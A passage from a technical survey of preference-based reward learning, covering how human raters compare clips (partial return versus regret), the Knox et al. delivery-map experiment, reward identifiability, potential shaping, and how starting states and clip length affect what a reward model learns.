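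A and C still have the same partial return, because each contains three steps with a penalty of 1 per step. Starting in the same state doesn't remove differences in the value of the end states. For those values to cancel, the clips would also have to end in the same state, as two routes between the same two points do. In a task without chance, all four quantities then agree. Such pairs are very comparable, but the program can learn only about the route from them.

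Total reward and regret also agree for whole runs. If two runs start in the same state and continue until the task ends, neither has any future reward left, so in a deterministic task the difference in total reward equals the difference in regret. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses whole trajectories for its simulated raters partly for this reason. The simulated raters can simply add up rewards and still give the kind of answers that people seem to give.

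### A car, a wall and a lottery ticket

Knox and colleagues illustrate the weakness of partial return with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts in a safe position and drives straight at the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a crash is likely from the start, but the car swerves and is only scraped. The scrape lowers the second clip's total reward, while the first car has not yet lost any reward. A rater who adds up the rewards in each clip would therefore prefer the first, even though that car is about to crash.

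In this case the end state matters more than the start. The car that escapes ranks higher by bootstrapped return, change in expected return and regret. A rater who took the 2017 instructions literally would choose the other car, because they would count only the events in each clip, and the escape clip includes a scrape while nothing bad happens in the other. Knox and colleagues suspect their readers would prefer the escape. That is probably right, but they appeal to intuition and did not test it.

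Chance complicates the comparison further. In their example, a lottery ticket costs 1 and wins 100 with a probability of one in a thousand. Buying it loses 0.9 on average, so the regret is 0.9 whether or not the ticket wins. A clip of someone buying a winning ticket therefore scores 99 points better than a clip of someone keeping their money on both partial return and change in expected return, but 0.9 worse on regret. In such a task, the bootstrapped return equals the starting value minus the regret plus luck. Starting both clips in the same state removes only the difference in starting value, so their returns can still differ because one agent was luckier.

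Knox and colleagues think people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training and the wording of the question influence which one they judge. With physical robots and in many games, the same action does not always have the same result, and a rater asked "Which clip is better?" is left to choose which to judge.

### What people chose on a delivery map

An experiment in the same 2022 paper provides the most direct evidence about what people compare. Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through the online job marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a delivery van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move costs $1 on an ordinary road and $2 on brick. Coins add $1 and roadblocks subtract $1. The run ends when the van reaches its destination, which earns $50, or hits a sheep, which loses $50.

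The participants practised on small maps that each taught one or two of these rules, then drove the van twice on the map used in the experiment. After that, they compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. The researchers had set the rewards and could work out the best route from every cell, so they could calculate the partial return and regret of every segment. They deliberately included many pairs in which partial return favoured one segment and regret favoured the other. The two segments had a common start in some pairs but not in others.

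The researchers then discarded the answers of 58 people who had done poorly on a comprehension test, and of another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

Regret predicted these preferences better than partial return did. On answers not used for fitting, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for a model that always guesses fifty-fifty. Very roughly, this means the regret model gave a probability of 56 per cent to the answers people chose, and the partial return model 54 per cent. Neither could have come close to zero loss, since every "same" answer has a loss of at least 0.69 under any model. Even allowing for this, both models leave much of the participants' behaviour unexplained.

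A narrower test supports the same conclusion. The researchers grouped pairs of segments that had the same difference in partial return, so partial return could not explain differences in the answers within a group. People still tended to prefer the segment in which the van's prospects improved more from start to end, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

They also fitted a more flexible model with separate weights for the starting value, the partial return and the end value. These weights would be in the ratio 0 : 1 : 0 if people compared partial returns, and −1 : 1 : 1 if they compared regrets. The fitted ratio was −0.53 : 1 : 0.94. People gave the end value almost the full weight that regret requires, but the starting value only about half. This model also predicted the answers best, with a loss of 0.55.

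This is probably the study's most informative number for mixed starting states. It suggests that raters notice when an agent had a head start and make some allowance for it, but not enough. If the fitted weights carried over to the worked example, about 72 per cent of raters would choose clip A, whereas regret predicts 99.8 per cent and bootstrapped return predicts 27 per cent.

When raters correct fully for where a clip starts, their judgement of the clip is a sum of judgements about single steps, which a reward model that scores single steps can represent. When they correct by half, part of the starting value remains in every answer. The reward model can account for that remainder only by crediting steps taken in good positions, whether or not the agent did anything to get there. If both clips start in the same situation, the remainder cancels whatever its size, so the reward model can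 be fitted without knowing how much raters correct.

### Policies learned from the answers

To test whether the model that described the answers better also led to better behaviour, Knox and colleagues fitted reward functions to the human answers under each model, calculated the best policy for each reward function, and scored its driving with the true rewards. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to nearly optimal driving, though the regret model usually scored slightly higher. With roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to nearly optimal driving more often.

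They also tried a model that includes the end value but not the starting value, because they found it plausible that people ignore how a clip began. It never did better than regret at producing either nearly optimal driving or driving that was better than random. Like the fitted weights, this suggests that the starting state has some influence.

Partial return would have done much worse without a second round of data collection, which the researchers added solely to help it. After a first round of 1,437 answers, the policy learned with partial return scored −12.7 and the policy learned with regret scored 0.999, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1. The first round lacked pairs in which one run ended earlier than the other. Without such pairs, a program that assumes partial return cannot tell whether an extra move costs or earns money, because adding a constant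 to every step's reward does not affect comparisons of equal length. The failure is therefore evidence about runs that can end early, and only weak evidence about starting states.

### How far the experiment reaches

The study covers one small map, where nothing happens by chance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that regret and change in expected return are then the same, so the experiment cannot show whether people care about good decisions or good outcomes. The results also come from a selected group. The data leave out nearly two thirds of the participants, and the rest had learned the exact value of everything on the map, unlike contractors who have read two sentences about a robot.

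The regret model further assumes that raters can tell the best action from a worse one. Knox and colleagues deliberately designed their map so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to work out the best route from most cells, and regret still predicted their answers better than partial return did. Regret is harder to judge for a walking robot. When the robot stumbles, a rater would have to know how well the best possible controller could have recovered from the same lean at the same speed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have since tried training raters to follow a chosen preference model, but raters can still apply regret only to tasks they understand.

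### Raters who are wrong about the future

Marklund and Van Roy regard this assumption as the main flaw of the regret model. One reason to build AI systems is to make good decisions where people cannot, so a method that needs raters to recognise the best decision may fail where it would be most useful.

In one example, an agent has to reach a treasure on a grid quickly. One clip shows a single step to the left edge, and the other shows two steps towards the treasure. A rater who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the agent back on the right, will prefer the step to the edge. A program that uses the correct map, and treats the rater as using it too, can account for this preference only by assigning reward to something at the left edge, even though the preference came from the rater's false belief about the grid.

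With bootstrapped return, the program fits a reward $r$ and a value estimate $V$ together. The rater's false belief can go into $V$, as too high a value for the left edge, and leave $r$ correct. The program then discards $V$ and trains the agent on $r$. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two conditions. Some reward function must express what the rater wants over the very long run, and the rater must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The imagined future may be wrong, but the starting state must make no difference to it in the long run. A rater who believes that some mistakes are permanent would not meet this last requirement.

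They also tested the idea on a 5 by 5 grid with two simulated raters. Both wanted the agent to reach the top right corner and stay there, but one believed the grid wraps around. The program recovered the same reward function from both sets of answers. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1, for rewards between 0 and 1. That is a lot for 25 cells, even though the program had to learn each cell separately. Learning was slower when the value estimates were large compared with the rewards, and faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the estimates then cancelled.

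No people took part, so these results do not show that raters compare bootstrapped returns. Marklund and Van Roy cite the 2017 finding that learned reward functions assigned reward to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, as a sign that choices reflect expectations about the future. That support is weak because the finding came from a simulated rater whose choices depended only on the rewards inside each clip, so the anticipation must have come from fitting the reward function. The Enduro contractors, who rewarded progress towards passing a car, are a better example of choices that reflect such expectations.

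The delivery experiment partly supports the proposal. The end state influenced raters almost exactly as much as bootstrapped return implies, but the starting state also had some influence, which bootstrapped return does not include. The comparison is not quite fair, because Knox and colleagues calculated the state values from the best routes, while Marklund and Van Roy mean whatever values the raters had in mind.

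Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) adopt a similar formula for a different reason in *SP3O*, which presents a method for training a policy directly from comparisons of segments, without fitting a reward model. The segments may start in different states. They also object that a rater may not know the best policy, so they assume instead that the rater adds up the rewards in the clip and then estimates how the policy shown in the clip would continue from the last step. This estimate seems easier to make, since someone who sees a robot moving away from its goal can guess that it will keep doing badly without knowing what an expert controller would do.

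The policy a rater imagines taking over after a clip ends can reverse their answer. Suppose a clip ends with a robot leaning far forward at high speed. The best controller might turn the lean into a sprint, but the half-trained controller in the clip will probably fall. A rater would therefore rate the clip highly only if they had the best controller in mind. But Assmus and colleagues also leave out the value of the starting state, so in their model a clip still gets credit for starting in a better situation. In the worked example, if the policy needs twice as many steps as necessary to reach the goal, clip A scores −3 − 14 = −17 and clip B scores −3 − 12 = −15. The lead of clip B, the badly played one, grows from 1 to 2.

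### If the program assumes the wrong quantity

Nobody knows exactly what raters compare, so it matters how much a wrong assumption affects the learned reward. Marklund and Van Roy work through the combinations of assumption and rater behavior for unlimited data. A program that assumes bootstrapped return also learns a correct reward from raters who only add up rewards, because it can set all the value estimates to zero. But a program that assumes partial return will generally learn the wrong reward from raters who take the future into account.

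Assuming that raters judge by regret can also lead to errors. Marklund and Van Roy describe a world with a good state and a bad state. In the good state, staying earns a slightly negative reward, while moving earns zero but leads to the bad state, where every action earns −1. Raters who add up single-step rewards will prefer moving to staying. An algorithm that treats their answers as judgements about the best decision will learn that the agent should leave the good state.

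In practice the likeliest mismatch is a different one. Nearly all programs assume partial return, and people's answers look more like regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, examine what a program learns in that case. The program looks for a number for each step such that the sums over the clips explain the answers. If raters compare regrets, the numbers that do this are the negative regrets of the single steps:

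$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

This is the *optimal advantage*, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for every other action. The program treats these numbers as rewards. In the worked example, the true reward is −1 for a step in any direction. A program trained on regret-based answers would instead learn 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away from it.

This error can be harmless and even helpful. If the highest learned number in every state is exactly 0, the agent's total can't exceed 0, and it reaches 0 only by taking a best action every time. The same policies are then best for both the learned numbers and the true reward. Training can also be faster, because the agent learns right after each step whether it was good, instead of having to wait until it reaches the goal. In a simulation with 100 small grids, agents did learn faster from advantages estimated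 from regret-based answers than from the true reward. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be why the partial return model has worked so well in practice despite describing people poorly. They add that reinforcement learning is unnecessary if the learned numbers are known to be advantages, because the agent can just choose the action with the highest number.

The condition about the highest number can fail because comparisons of equally long clips do not determine the constant that the program may add to every step. If the program adds 1.5 in the worked example, a step towards the goal gives 1.5 points and a step away gives −0.5. An agent that walks back and forth then gains 1 point per round trip indefinitely, and it never finishes because reaching the goal would end these gains. If the constant is too low, an agent that ought to keep going looks for a way to end the run.

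Knox and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grids, with a simulated rater that compared regrets. They compared agents that treated the learned numbers as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest number. The two kinds of agents did equally well in 1,005 of the runs. In 73 of the other 75, which kind did better depended, as they had predicted, on whether the agent could collect a positive total by going around a loop. As a partial remedy, they let clips continue past the end of an episode, with zero reward for each added step. This moved the highest number in each state closer to 0, though not all the way.

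Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem when they removed the endings from their tasks. If no run can end early, adding a constant to the reward raises every policy's total by the same amount and does not change which policy is best. Removing the endings therefore also made their method less sensitive to what the raters were comparing.

A learned advantage is also tied to the environment in which people gave their answers, and no choice of constant can fix this. If a road on the delivery map closed, the true rewards would still be correct, and a van trained on them could find a new route. But the learned advantages would still favour the turn towards the closed road.

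## What same-start and different-start comparisons reveal about the reward

Even if raters answered every possible comparison thousands of times, always in line with one preference model, their answers might not determine the reward function, because two different reward functions can predict exactly the same answers. A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited comparisons would determine it. A weaker condition is often enough, namely that every reward function that fits the answers has the same best policies as the true one.

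Both versions depend on whether the clips share a starting state and on how long they are. Most of the results below assume that raters add up the rewards in each clip, although people seem to do this only partly.

### Potential shaping

Take any reward function and give each state $s$ a number of points $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*. When the agent moves from one state to the next, it collects the points of the new state and hands back the points of the old one:

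$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This change is called *potential shaping*. (The full definition also allows for discounting, which makes later rewards count for less.) Over a clip of $k$ steps, the agent collects and hands back the points of every state in the middle, so only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r'_t = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t + \Phi(s_k) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If two clips share a start state and an end state, a preference between them can't reveal any potential-based shaping in the reward. If they share only the start state, the potentials of the two end states still affect the preference.

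Potential shaping never changes which policies are best, as Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. The final state of a run has a potential of zero, so shaping changes the run's total reward only by $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent's actions don't affect the starting state $s_0$, so every policy's expected total shifts by the same amount. Shaping therefore also preserves the ranking of mediocre policies, which is useful because training rarely finds the best policy.

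The learned advantages in the goal-reaching example, 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, are a case of potential shaping. Setting each state's potential to its state value turns the true reward of −1 per step into these numbers. A step towards the goal raises the state value by 1, which brings the reward to 0, and a step away lowers it by 1, which brings the reward to −2.

### What unlimited comparisons can fix

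*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves that if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, comparisons of all possible segments, of any length and from any state, determine the reward of every step that can happen. Comparisons of whole runs from the environment's initial states determine the reward only up to potential shaping that gives all the initial states the same potential, and they do not constrain the reward of steps that the agent can never reach.

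The proof of the first result compares a single step with a segment of length zero, in which the agent does nothing and earns nothing. If the step has reward $r$, raters prefer it with probability $P = e^r/(e^r + 1)$, so

$$r = \log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

The step's reward is 1 if raters choose it 73 per cent of the time and 0 if they choose it half the time. Repeating this calculation for every step gives the whole reward function.

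By comparing whole runs, the program can learn how much more or less each run earns than a chosen reference run. It cannot learn the reference run's total or when in a run the reward arrived. These gaps do no harm while the environment stays the same. But if a road on the delivery map closed, the van could drive into a barrier for the first time, and its learned reward for doing so could be anything.

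These results assume unlimited data and raters who make mistakes at exactly the rate the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The algorithm infers the size of a reward from how often raters pick the worse clip. A rater who never makes a mistake therefore reveals less, because their answers show only which clip is better, not by how much.

Knox and colleagues give the example of an agent that can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, but if the prize were 9, it would be worth −0.5. An error-free rater ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so these rankings don't show whether the agent should gamble.

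A Bradley-Terry rater would choose safety over a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and over a win of 9 about once in 8,000. In principle, one could infer the size of the prize from these rates, but nobody could measure rates this low. Ordinary rater errors would also hide them. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time.

In a simulation by Knox and colleagues, noise in the rater's answers helped with limited data for one pair of payoffs but not for another. They tested each pair on ten small grids, with 3,000 comparisons per grid and a simulated rater that added up rewards. When the gamble could win 100 or lose 1,000, noisy answers led to nearly optimal behavior in all ten grids, and error-free answers in none. When it could win 1,000 or lose 50, neither kind of answer worked in any grid, probably because a prize of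 1,000 is so large that the rater almost never errs.

Whether people's mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model is a separate question. In the delivery experiment, Knox and colleagues added a constant rate of random answers to each preference model, but this did not improve the predictions. That is mildly reassuring, although they had already removed participants who seemed careless or confused.

### Comparing across two states

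A two-state example shows what comparing runs with different starts can add. In state A, one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. In state B, one earns 6 and the other earns 5. Every action ends the run.

If both clips start in the same state, whether A or B, the rewards for the two actions differ by 1, so raters choose the better action with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. These answers cannot show that B is the better state. A reward function that gives 101 and 100 in state A fits them just as well as the true one, but an agent trained on it would go to the wrong state.

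If one clip shows the agent taking the better action in state A, which earns 1, and the other shows it taking the worse action in state B, which earns 5, raters choose the first clip with probability $1/(1+e^{4})$, or about 0.02. The program can infer from this one comparison that the worse action in B earns 4 more than the better action in A.

Knowing which state is better matters if the agent's own actions decide which state it reaches. Suppose a corridor has one door to state A and another to state B, and B is better. The agent has to know this to choose the right door. If a coin toss decides the state instead, the best policy is to take the better action in whichever state comes up, and comparisons within each state are enough to find it. A walking robot is mostly like the agent in the corridor, since whether it is upright or on its back depends largely on what it did earlier.

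Because of this difference, a method designed for one kind of comparison may not work with the other. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* treats comparisons within a single state and comparisons of trajectories as separate kinds of feedback, neither of which reduces directly to the other.

A common start can also provide the missing information if it comes early enough. Suppose both clips begin in the corridor. In the first, the agent goes through door A and earns 1, and in the second, it goes through door B and earns 5. Raters would again choose the first with probability 0.02. Clips that both start in A, or both in B, lack this information because they begin after the agent has chosen between the two states. But a robot may need several seconds to get up and start running, so a clip covering the whole change would have to be long. With different starts, raters can compare situations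 that are far apart in time using short clips.

### The constant that equal lengths hide

Comparing clips of equal length leaves one constant in the reward undetermined, even when the clips start in different states, because adding the same number to the reward at every step doesn't change the probability of any answer.

Knox and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best when runs can end at different times. Suppose an agent can leave a building through a near exit, which takes one step with a reward of −3, or a far exit, which takes two steps with a reward of −1 each. The far exit is better, with a total of −2 against −3. Subtracting 2 from every reward changes the totals to −5 for the near exit and −6 for the far one, so the near exit becomes better. Comparisons of equally long clips cannot distinguish the two reward functions.

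This is consistent with the proof by Skalse and colleagues that comparisons of segments determine every reward, because their segments can have any length. Subtracting 2 from every reward changes the total for a single step but not the total for a segment of length zero, so comparing the two reveals the constant. They left open what happens if all segments must have a certain length, as they do in nearly all experiments.

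The table shows what the comparisons leave undetermined about the reward when raters add up rewards and follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The last two rows follow from the arguments above.

| What raters compare | What remains open | Can it change the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of any length, from any state | Nothing about steps that can happen | No |
| Whole runs from the initial states | Potential shaping, and steps never reached | Not in the same environment |
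| Single steps from any state | One constant for the whole environment | Yes, if runs can end early |
| Single steps from the same state | One constant for each state | Yes, if actions affect which state comes next |

Comparisons of single steps also cannot show how much raters discount later rewards, because a one-step clip has no later rewards. Knox and colleagues count the discount as another thing these comparisons fail to identify, and it matters because it can change which policy is best.

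A rater can't watch an empty clip, so Knox and colleagues used a substitute in the delivery experiment. They took clips in which the van's run ended, cut off the first move, and added an empty step after the ending with its reward fixed at 0. They paired each new clip with its original. The two differ by a single move, so the rater's choice shows whether that move costs or earns money.

The partial return model needed these pairs, which the first round of answers lacked. When the researchers removed only these pairs from the full data, the policy learned with that model again drove far worse than a random policy, while the policy learned with the regret model stayed nearly optimal.

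The substitute works only if raters also consider the time after the ending worth nothing. Knox and colleagues are not sure they do. A rater might prefer a quick ending because it frees the agent for other work.

Other programs set the constant by convention. For example, Christiano and colleagues shift the learned rewards so that they average zero. In a task where every step has a reward of -1, this shift makes every step worth 0, and the agent no longer gains anything by finishing. The convention is therefore safe only when the constant doesn't affect which behavior is best.

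The hidden constant mattered very little in the 2017 experiments because the researchers had replaced early endings, which would have given away part of the task, with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. In the Atari games, they also hid the loss of a life and the end of a game from the agent. Knox and colleagues suspect that the hidden constant is part of the reason researchers so often force all runs to the same length, although they know of nobody who has justified the practice that way.

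### More information, but more room for error

The comparison between states A and B was so informative because the program assumed that raters add up rewards. If raters judge regret instead, the program will infer the wrong rewards from the same comparison. Earning 1 in state A is the best the agent can do there, so the regret is 0. Earning 5 in state B has a regret of 1, because the agent could have earned 6. Raters would choose the clip from A with probability 0.73. A program that assumes partial return would conclude that the better action in A earns one more than the worse action in B, and therefore that the two states are equally good.

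The delivery experiment suggested that people correct for the starting state by about half. The table applies this to the example.

| How the rater treats the starting state | Chance of choosing the better action, same start | Chance of choosing 1 in A over 5 in B | B's advantage, as a program that assumes partial return would learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its value | 0.73 | 0.02 | 5 (correct) |
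| Subtracts half its value | 0.73 | 0.18 | 2.5 |
| Subtracts its full value | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |

When both segments start in the same state, the rater's answers are the same in every row, so the program interprets them correctly whichever kind of rater it has. But these answers provide no evidence about whether state B is better than state A. A neural network fitted to them would still rank the two states, in a way that depends on how it generalises from one to the other. Comparisons between segments with different starts provide that evidence, but the program can draw a confident, wrong conclusion from it if its preference model is wrong.

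Different starts matter much less if raters judge regret and the program assumes that they do. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited regret-based comparisons of segments of any fixed length identify the best policies, whether or not raters make mistakes. A segment has zero regret exactly when it contains only best actions, and such segments rank above all others. Pairs with a common start would be enough for this argument, because every state has at least one continuation with zero regret. In the corridor, a rater would see that choosing door A has a regret of 5, and would not need to compare the two rooms directly.

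That is a good argument for common starts if people judge mainly by regret. But a program based on regret has to estimate how well the agent could have done under each candidate reward function, which takes more computing. Wrongly assuming regret can also do more harm than wrongly assuming partial return. Knox and colleagues deliberately mismatched the rater and the program in simulations on 100 small grids. Programs based on partial return did better with regret-based answers than programs based on regret did with answers based on partial return. The segments in these simulations began in random cells, so the results do not show how much of the harm a common start would have prevented.

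### Ways to even out the starts

**Restarting from a chosen state.** A program that can restart a simulator from a saved state still has to choose which state to use. The corridor example suggests choosing states shortly before an important decision, so that the clips include the decision's consequences. A method described in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* does something similar for single actions. It tries each action from a given state and then follows the current policy, so that the comparison takes long-term results into account.

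*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* uses same-start comparisons for a simulated off-road robot. Existing policies and planners produced several runs for each layout of start, goal and obstacles. A person then compared 350 pairs of runs, with both runs in a pair from the same layout. The robot does not choose its layout, so the learned reward does not need to capture whether one layout is better than another. The researchers also kept a hand-written reward for reaching the goal safely and added the learned reward to it.

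They recognised that the comparisons do not determine the reward for each step, so they penalised learned rewards that were large or changed abruptly between steps. The penalty on size also fixes the hidden constant by keeping the rewards close to zero. With the learned reward added, the robot reached its goal in 77.5 per cent of runs, compared with 67.5 per cent for the hand-written reward alone. The tests varied the training loss but not how clips were paired, so the improvement can't be credited to the common starts.

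With a physical robot, the program could search past runs for two segments that begin in nearly the same state. The usual selection methods don't do this. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, describes several that all start by drawing random pairs from the agent's recorded experience. One measures distances between the states in different pairs to make the questions more varied, and a similar measurement could help find matching starts. But close matches would be rare for a robot with many joints, and even a small difference in lean can decide whether it falls.

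*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* also covers methods that ask which of two states is better. Such questions could show whether B is better than A, which same-start comparisons leave out. Skalse and colleagues proved that two kinds of data together always narrow down the reward function more than either does alone, provided that each rules out some reward functions that the other allows. However, raters have to judge a state by what they expect to happen next, and they may be wrong about that.

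Christiano and colleagues and Knox and colleagues both gave raters a "can't tell" button and discarded those answers. This is better than pushing raters to call a mismatched pair a tie, which the program would treat as evidence that the two totals are equal. But if raters mostly decline pairs that have little in common, the program loses the comparisons that connect distant situations, and the remaining data have some of the same gaps as same-start comparisons. Knox and colleagues mention that a program might also be able to learn from the "can't tell" answers.

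The delivery data almost allow a direct test of same against different starts. In the first round, Knox and colleagues sorted the possible pairs into groups, some with a common start and some without, and drew up to 20 pairs from each group for every combination of reward and state-value differences they wanted to cover. They analysed all the groups together, but the answers are public, so other researchers could fit one reward function to each kind of pair and compare the resulting driving. They would have to treat the pairs with the cut-off first move separately, because those clips always start in different places and, without them, a program that assumes partial return would probably fail for a reason unrelated to the starting states.

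## How long a clip should be

A longer clip takes more of the rater's time but gives them more context. It also changes how much the program learns from each answer and from each frame, and makes it harder to tell which step led to the preference. Most experiments measure only some of these four effects. Those with simulated raters, for example, don't capture the first two, because simulated raters need neither time nor context.

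### What raters' time suggested in 2017

Christiano and colleagues noticed that raters needed a while just to understand a short clip. For longer clips, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to the length. They also found longer clips much more helpful per clip but much less helpful per frame. They report these observations informally, without measurements.

When a clip is very short, raters spend most of their time working out what is happening, so extra frames add almost no rating time and make each answer more useful. Once rating time grows in proportion to clip length, doubling the clip doubles the time but less than doubles what the program learns. Raters' time is therefore best used on clips near the length where this proportional growth begins, and Christiano and colleagues tried to choose the shortest clip beyond that point.

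The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, which was 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and the Atari clips lasted 1.7 seconds, or 25 steps. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to how hard a clip is to judge unless the playing speed is also known.

Context matters most in the games, where raters often found clips easier to compare than single frames. A 1.7-second clip of Pong shows which way the ball is moving, while a still doesn't. The same length may have been too short for Qbert, where Christiano and colleagues suspected that the clips confused their raters.

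### Clips against single frames

In the best-known test of clip length, Christiano and colleagues (2017) cut the clips to one frame. Performance dropped sharply with the same number of comparisons (700), and they concluded that single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to match the longer clips. They ran this test only on the robot tasks, because their Atari reward model takes several consecutive frames as input.

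The drop probably occurred because each answer covered less behaviour. It can't have come from people misunderstanding still images, because a simulated rater gave the answers. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, however long they are. With single frames that bit applies to two steps, and with clips of 15 to 60 steps it applies to 30 to 120. This also fits the finding that longer clips help less per frame, since the same bit is spread over more frames.

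Clips also produce fewer ties than single frames when rewards are sparse. A simulated rater that sees no reward in either option can only call a tie. Suppose that one step in 50 earns a reward, independently of the others. Two single frames are then both without a reward 96 per cent of the time, while two 25-step clips are both without one only 36 per cent of the time. In the Atari experiments, such ties were fairly common but never made up a large majority of the answers. Christiano and colleagues say the reward model still learns a good deal from ties as long as there aren't too many.

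Clips of this length don't solve the problem of very rare rewards in games such as Montezuma's Revenge. If one step in 1,000 earns a reward, two 25-step clips will both contain no rewards 95 per cent of the time.

### Length and the starting state

Length also affects how much the starting state matters, depending on what the rater compares. In the earlier worked example, the well-played clip A starts farther from the goal than the badly played clip B. A rater who judges by bootstrapped return, which ignores the starting value, picks clip A 27 per cent of the time when the clips are three steps long, 73 per cent at four steps and 95 per cent at five. Clip B's head start stays the same size, but it loses more to bad decisions with each added step.

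If a rater only adds up rewards, a longer clip can make the comparison worse. Suppose one robot runs and earns 1 per step, while the other lies on its back and earns nothing. The Bradley-Terry model gives the runner an 88 per cent chance of being preferred after two steps and more than 99 per cent after five. The extra steps make the answer more certain without adding information about which robot is acting well.

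### When answers become too predictable

The program learns little from near-certain answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically how serious this problem can be when a person judges one segment at a time. Each run has $H$ steps, divided into $m$ equal segments, and the person gives each segment a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The probability of a thumbs up is the logistic function of the segment's total reward.

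If a segment has a total reward of 0, improving one action by 1 raises the chance of a thumbs up from 50 to 73 per cent. If the total is already 10, the same improvement raises it from 99.995 to 99.998 per cent, which nobody could detect without a vast number of answers. Du and colleagues prove that the reward the agent loses while learning contains a factor of about

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

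where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for a step. With 20 steps and a maximum reward of 1, the factor is about 22,000 for a single segment, 148 for two and 12 for four. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size in the worst case.

If the person reports the total reward in each segment instead of a thumbs up or down, more segments hardly help. The total doesn't flatten out as it grows, so a long segment shows a small improvement as clearly as a short one, apart from the noise.

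This argument for short segments only partly applies to comparisons. More segments per run also mean more answers, so part of the benefit comes from asking more often. In a comparison, the probability depends on the difference between two totals, and that difference can stay small even for long clips if the two agents are about equally good. The problem is worst for long clips of very unequal behaviour, like the runner and the robot on its back.

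The result also assumes that raters become more certain as a clip gets longer. Someone judging the average quality of a clip would be no more certain after ten seconds of mediocre walking than after two. Du and colleagues also mention a practical reason for using segments, independent of this formula. A person judging a drive can concentrate on one manoeuvre at a time, such as crossing an intersection or parking. But manoeuvres vary in length, and the theory covers only segments of equal length.

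### Which step earned the preference

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which steps were responsible for a result. A single comparison can't solve it, because the predicted answer depends only on the sum of the rewards over each clip. In a five-step clip, rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and rewards of 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 both add up to 5, so they give the same predicted answer. But a policy trained on the second set would learn that only the first action matters.

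Longer clips make it harder to infer the reward for each step, because each human preference covers more steps and there may be too few preferences to separate the steps' individual rewards.

Taranovic and colleagues blame many failures on a mismatch between two stages of training. The program learns to rank whole segments, but then uses its numbers for single steps, which it never learned to judge on their own. Their method, PAWS, keeps to whole segments throughout. It first fits an advantage function $A$ to the comparisons and adds up the advantages over each segment $\tau$ to get $A(\tau)$. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving every action in a segment the same weight,

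$$w(\tau) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{A(\tau)}{\lambda}\right).$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, a segment with a total of 2 counts about seven times as much as one with a total of 0. A small $\lambda$ makes the policy copy only a few of the best segments, while a large one makes it copy all segments about equally. PAWS sets $\lambda$ so that a chosen share of the segments effectively counts. In the robot-arm tests, that share was 10 per cent.

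With 500 simulated answers on ten robot-arm tasks, PAWS, which weights whole segments, succeeded 78 per cent of the time. When the same kind of advantage function weighted each step separately, success fell to between 63 and 67 per cent, depending on the type of network. With 50 answers, the success rate was 51 to 52 per cent for segments and 40 to 44 per cent for single steps.

Taranovic and colleagues then varied the segment length from one step upwards, keeping the total number of compared steps about equal. For example, they used 10,000 pairs of 64-step segments and 20,000 pairs of 32-step segments. With single-step weights, performance dropped sharply as soon as segments were longer than one step, and most of the drop had happened by about 16 steps. With whole-segment weights, performance stayed much steadier.

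Single steps did best for the standard kind of update, but this doesn't contradict the 2017 result, because the two studies held different quantities equal. Christiano and colleagues compared clip lengths using the same number of answers, while Taranovic and colleagues used the same number of steps. By the second rule, single steps would get 64 times as many comparisons as 64-step segments. Both results agree with the remark that longer clips help more per clip and less per frame. Taranovic and colleagues also say that single steps give a person too little context for a reliable judgement. Their simulated rater didn't need that context, because it scored each action by how likely an expert policy was to take it.

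Another test used a single advantage function, fitted to 500 comparisons of 64-step segments, and varied only the length of the pieces used to train the policy.

| Steps in each piece | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 | 78.2% |
| 32 | 75.8% |
| 16 | 69.9% |
| 8 | 64.3% |

These figures show that the learned numbers are more trustworthy when added up over many steps, as one would expect if errors on single steps partly cancel. Because the rater's clips were the same in every row, the figures are not evidence that people should watch longer clips.

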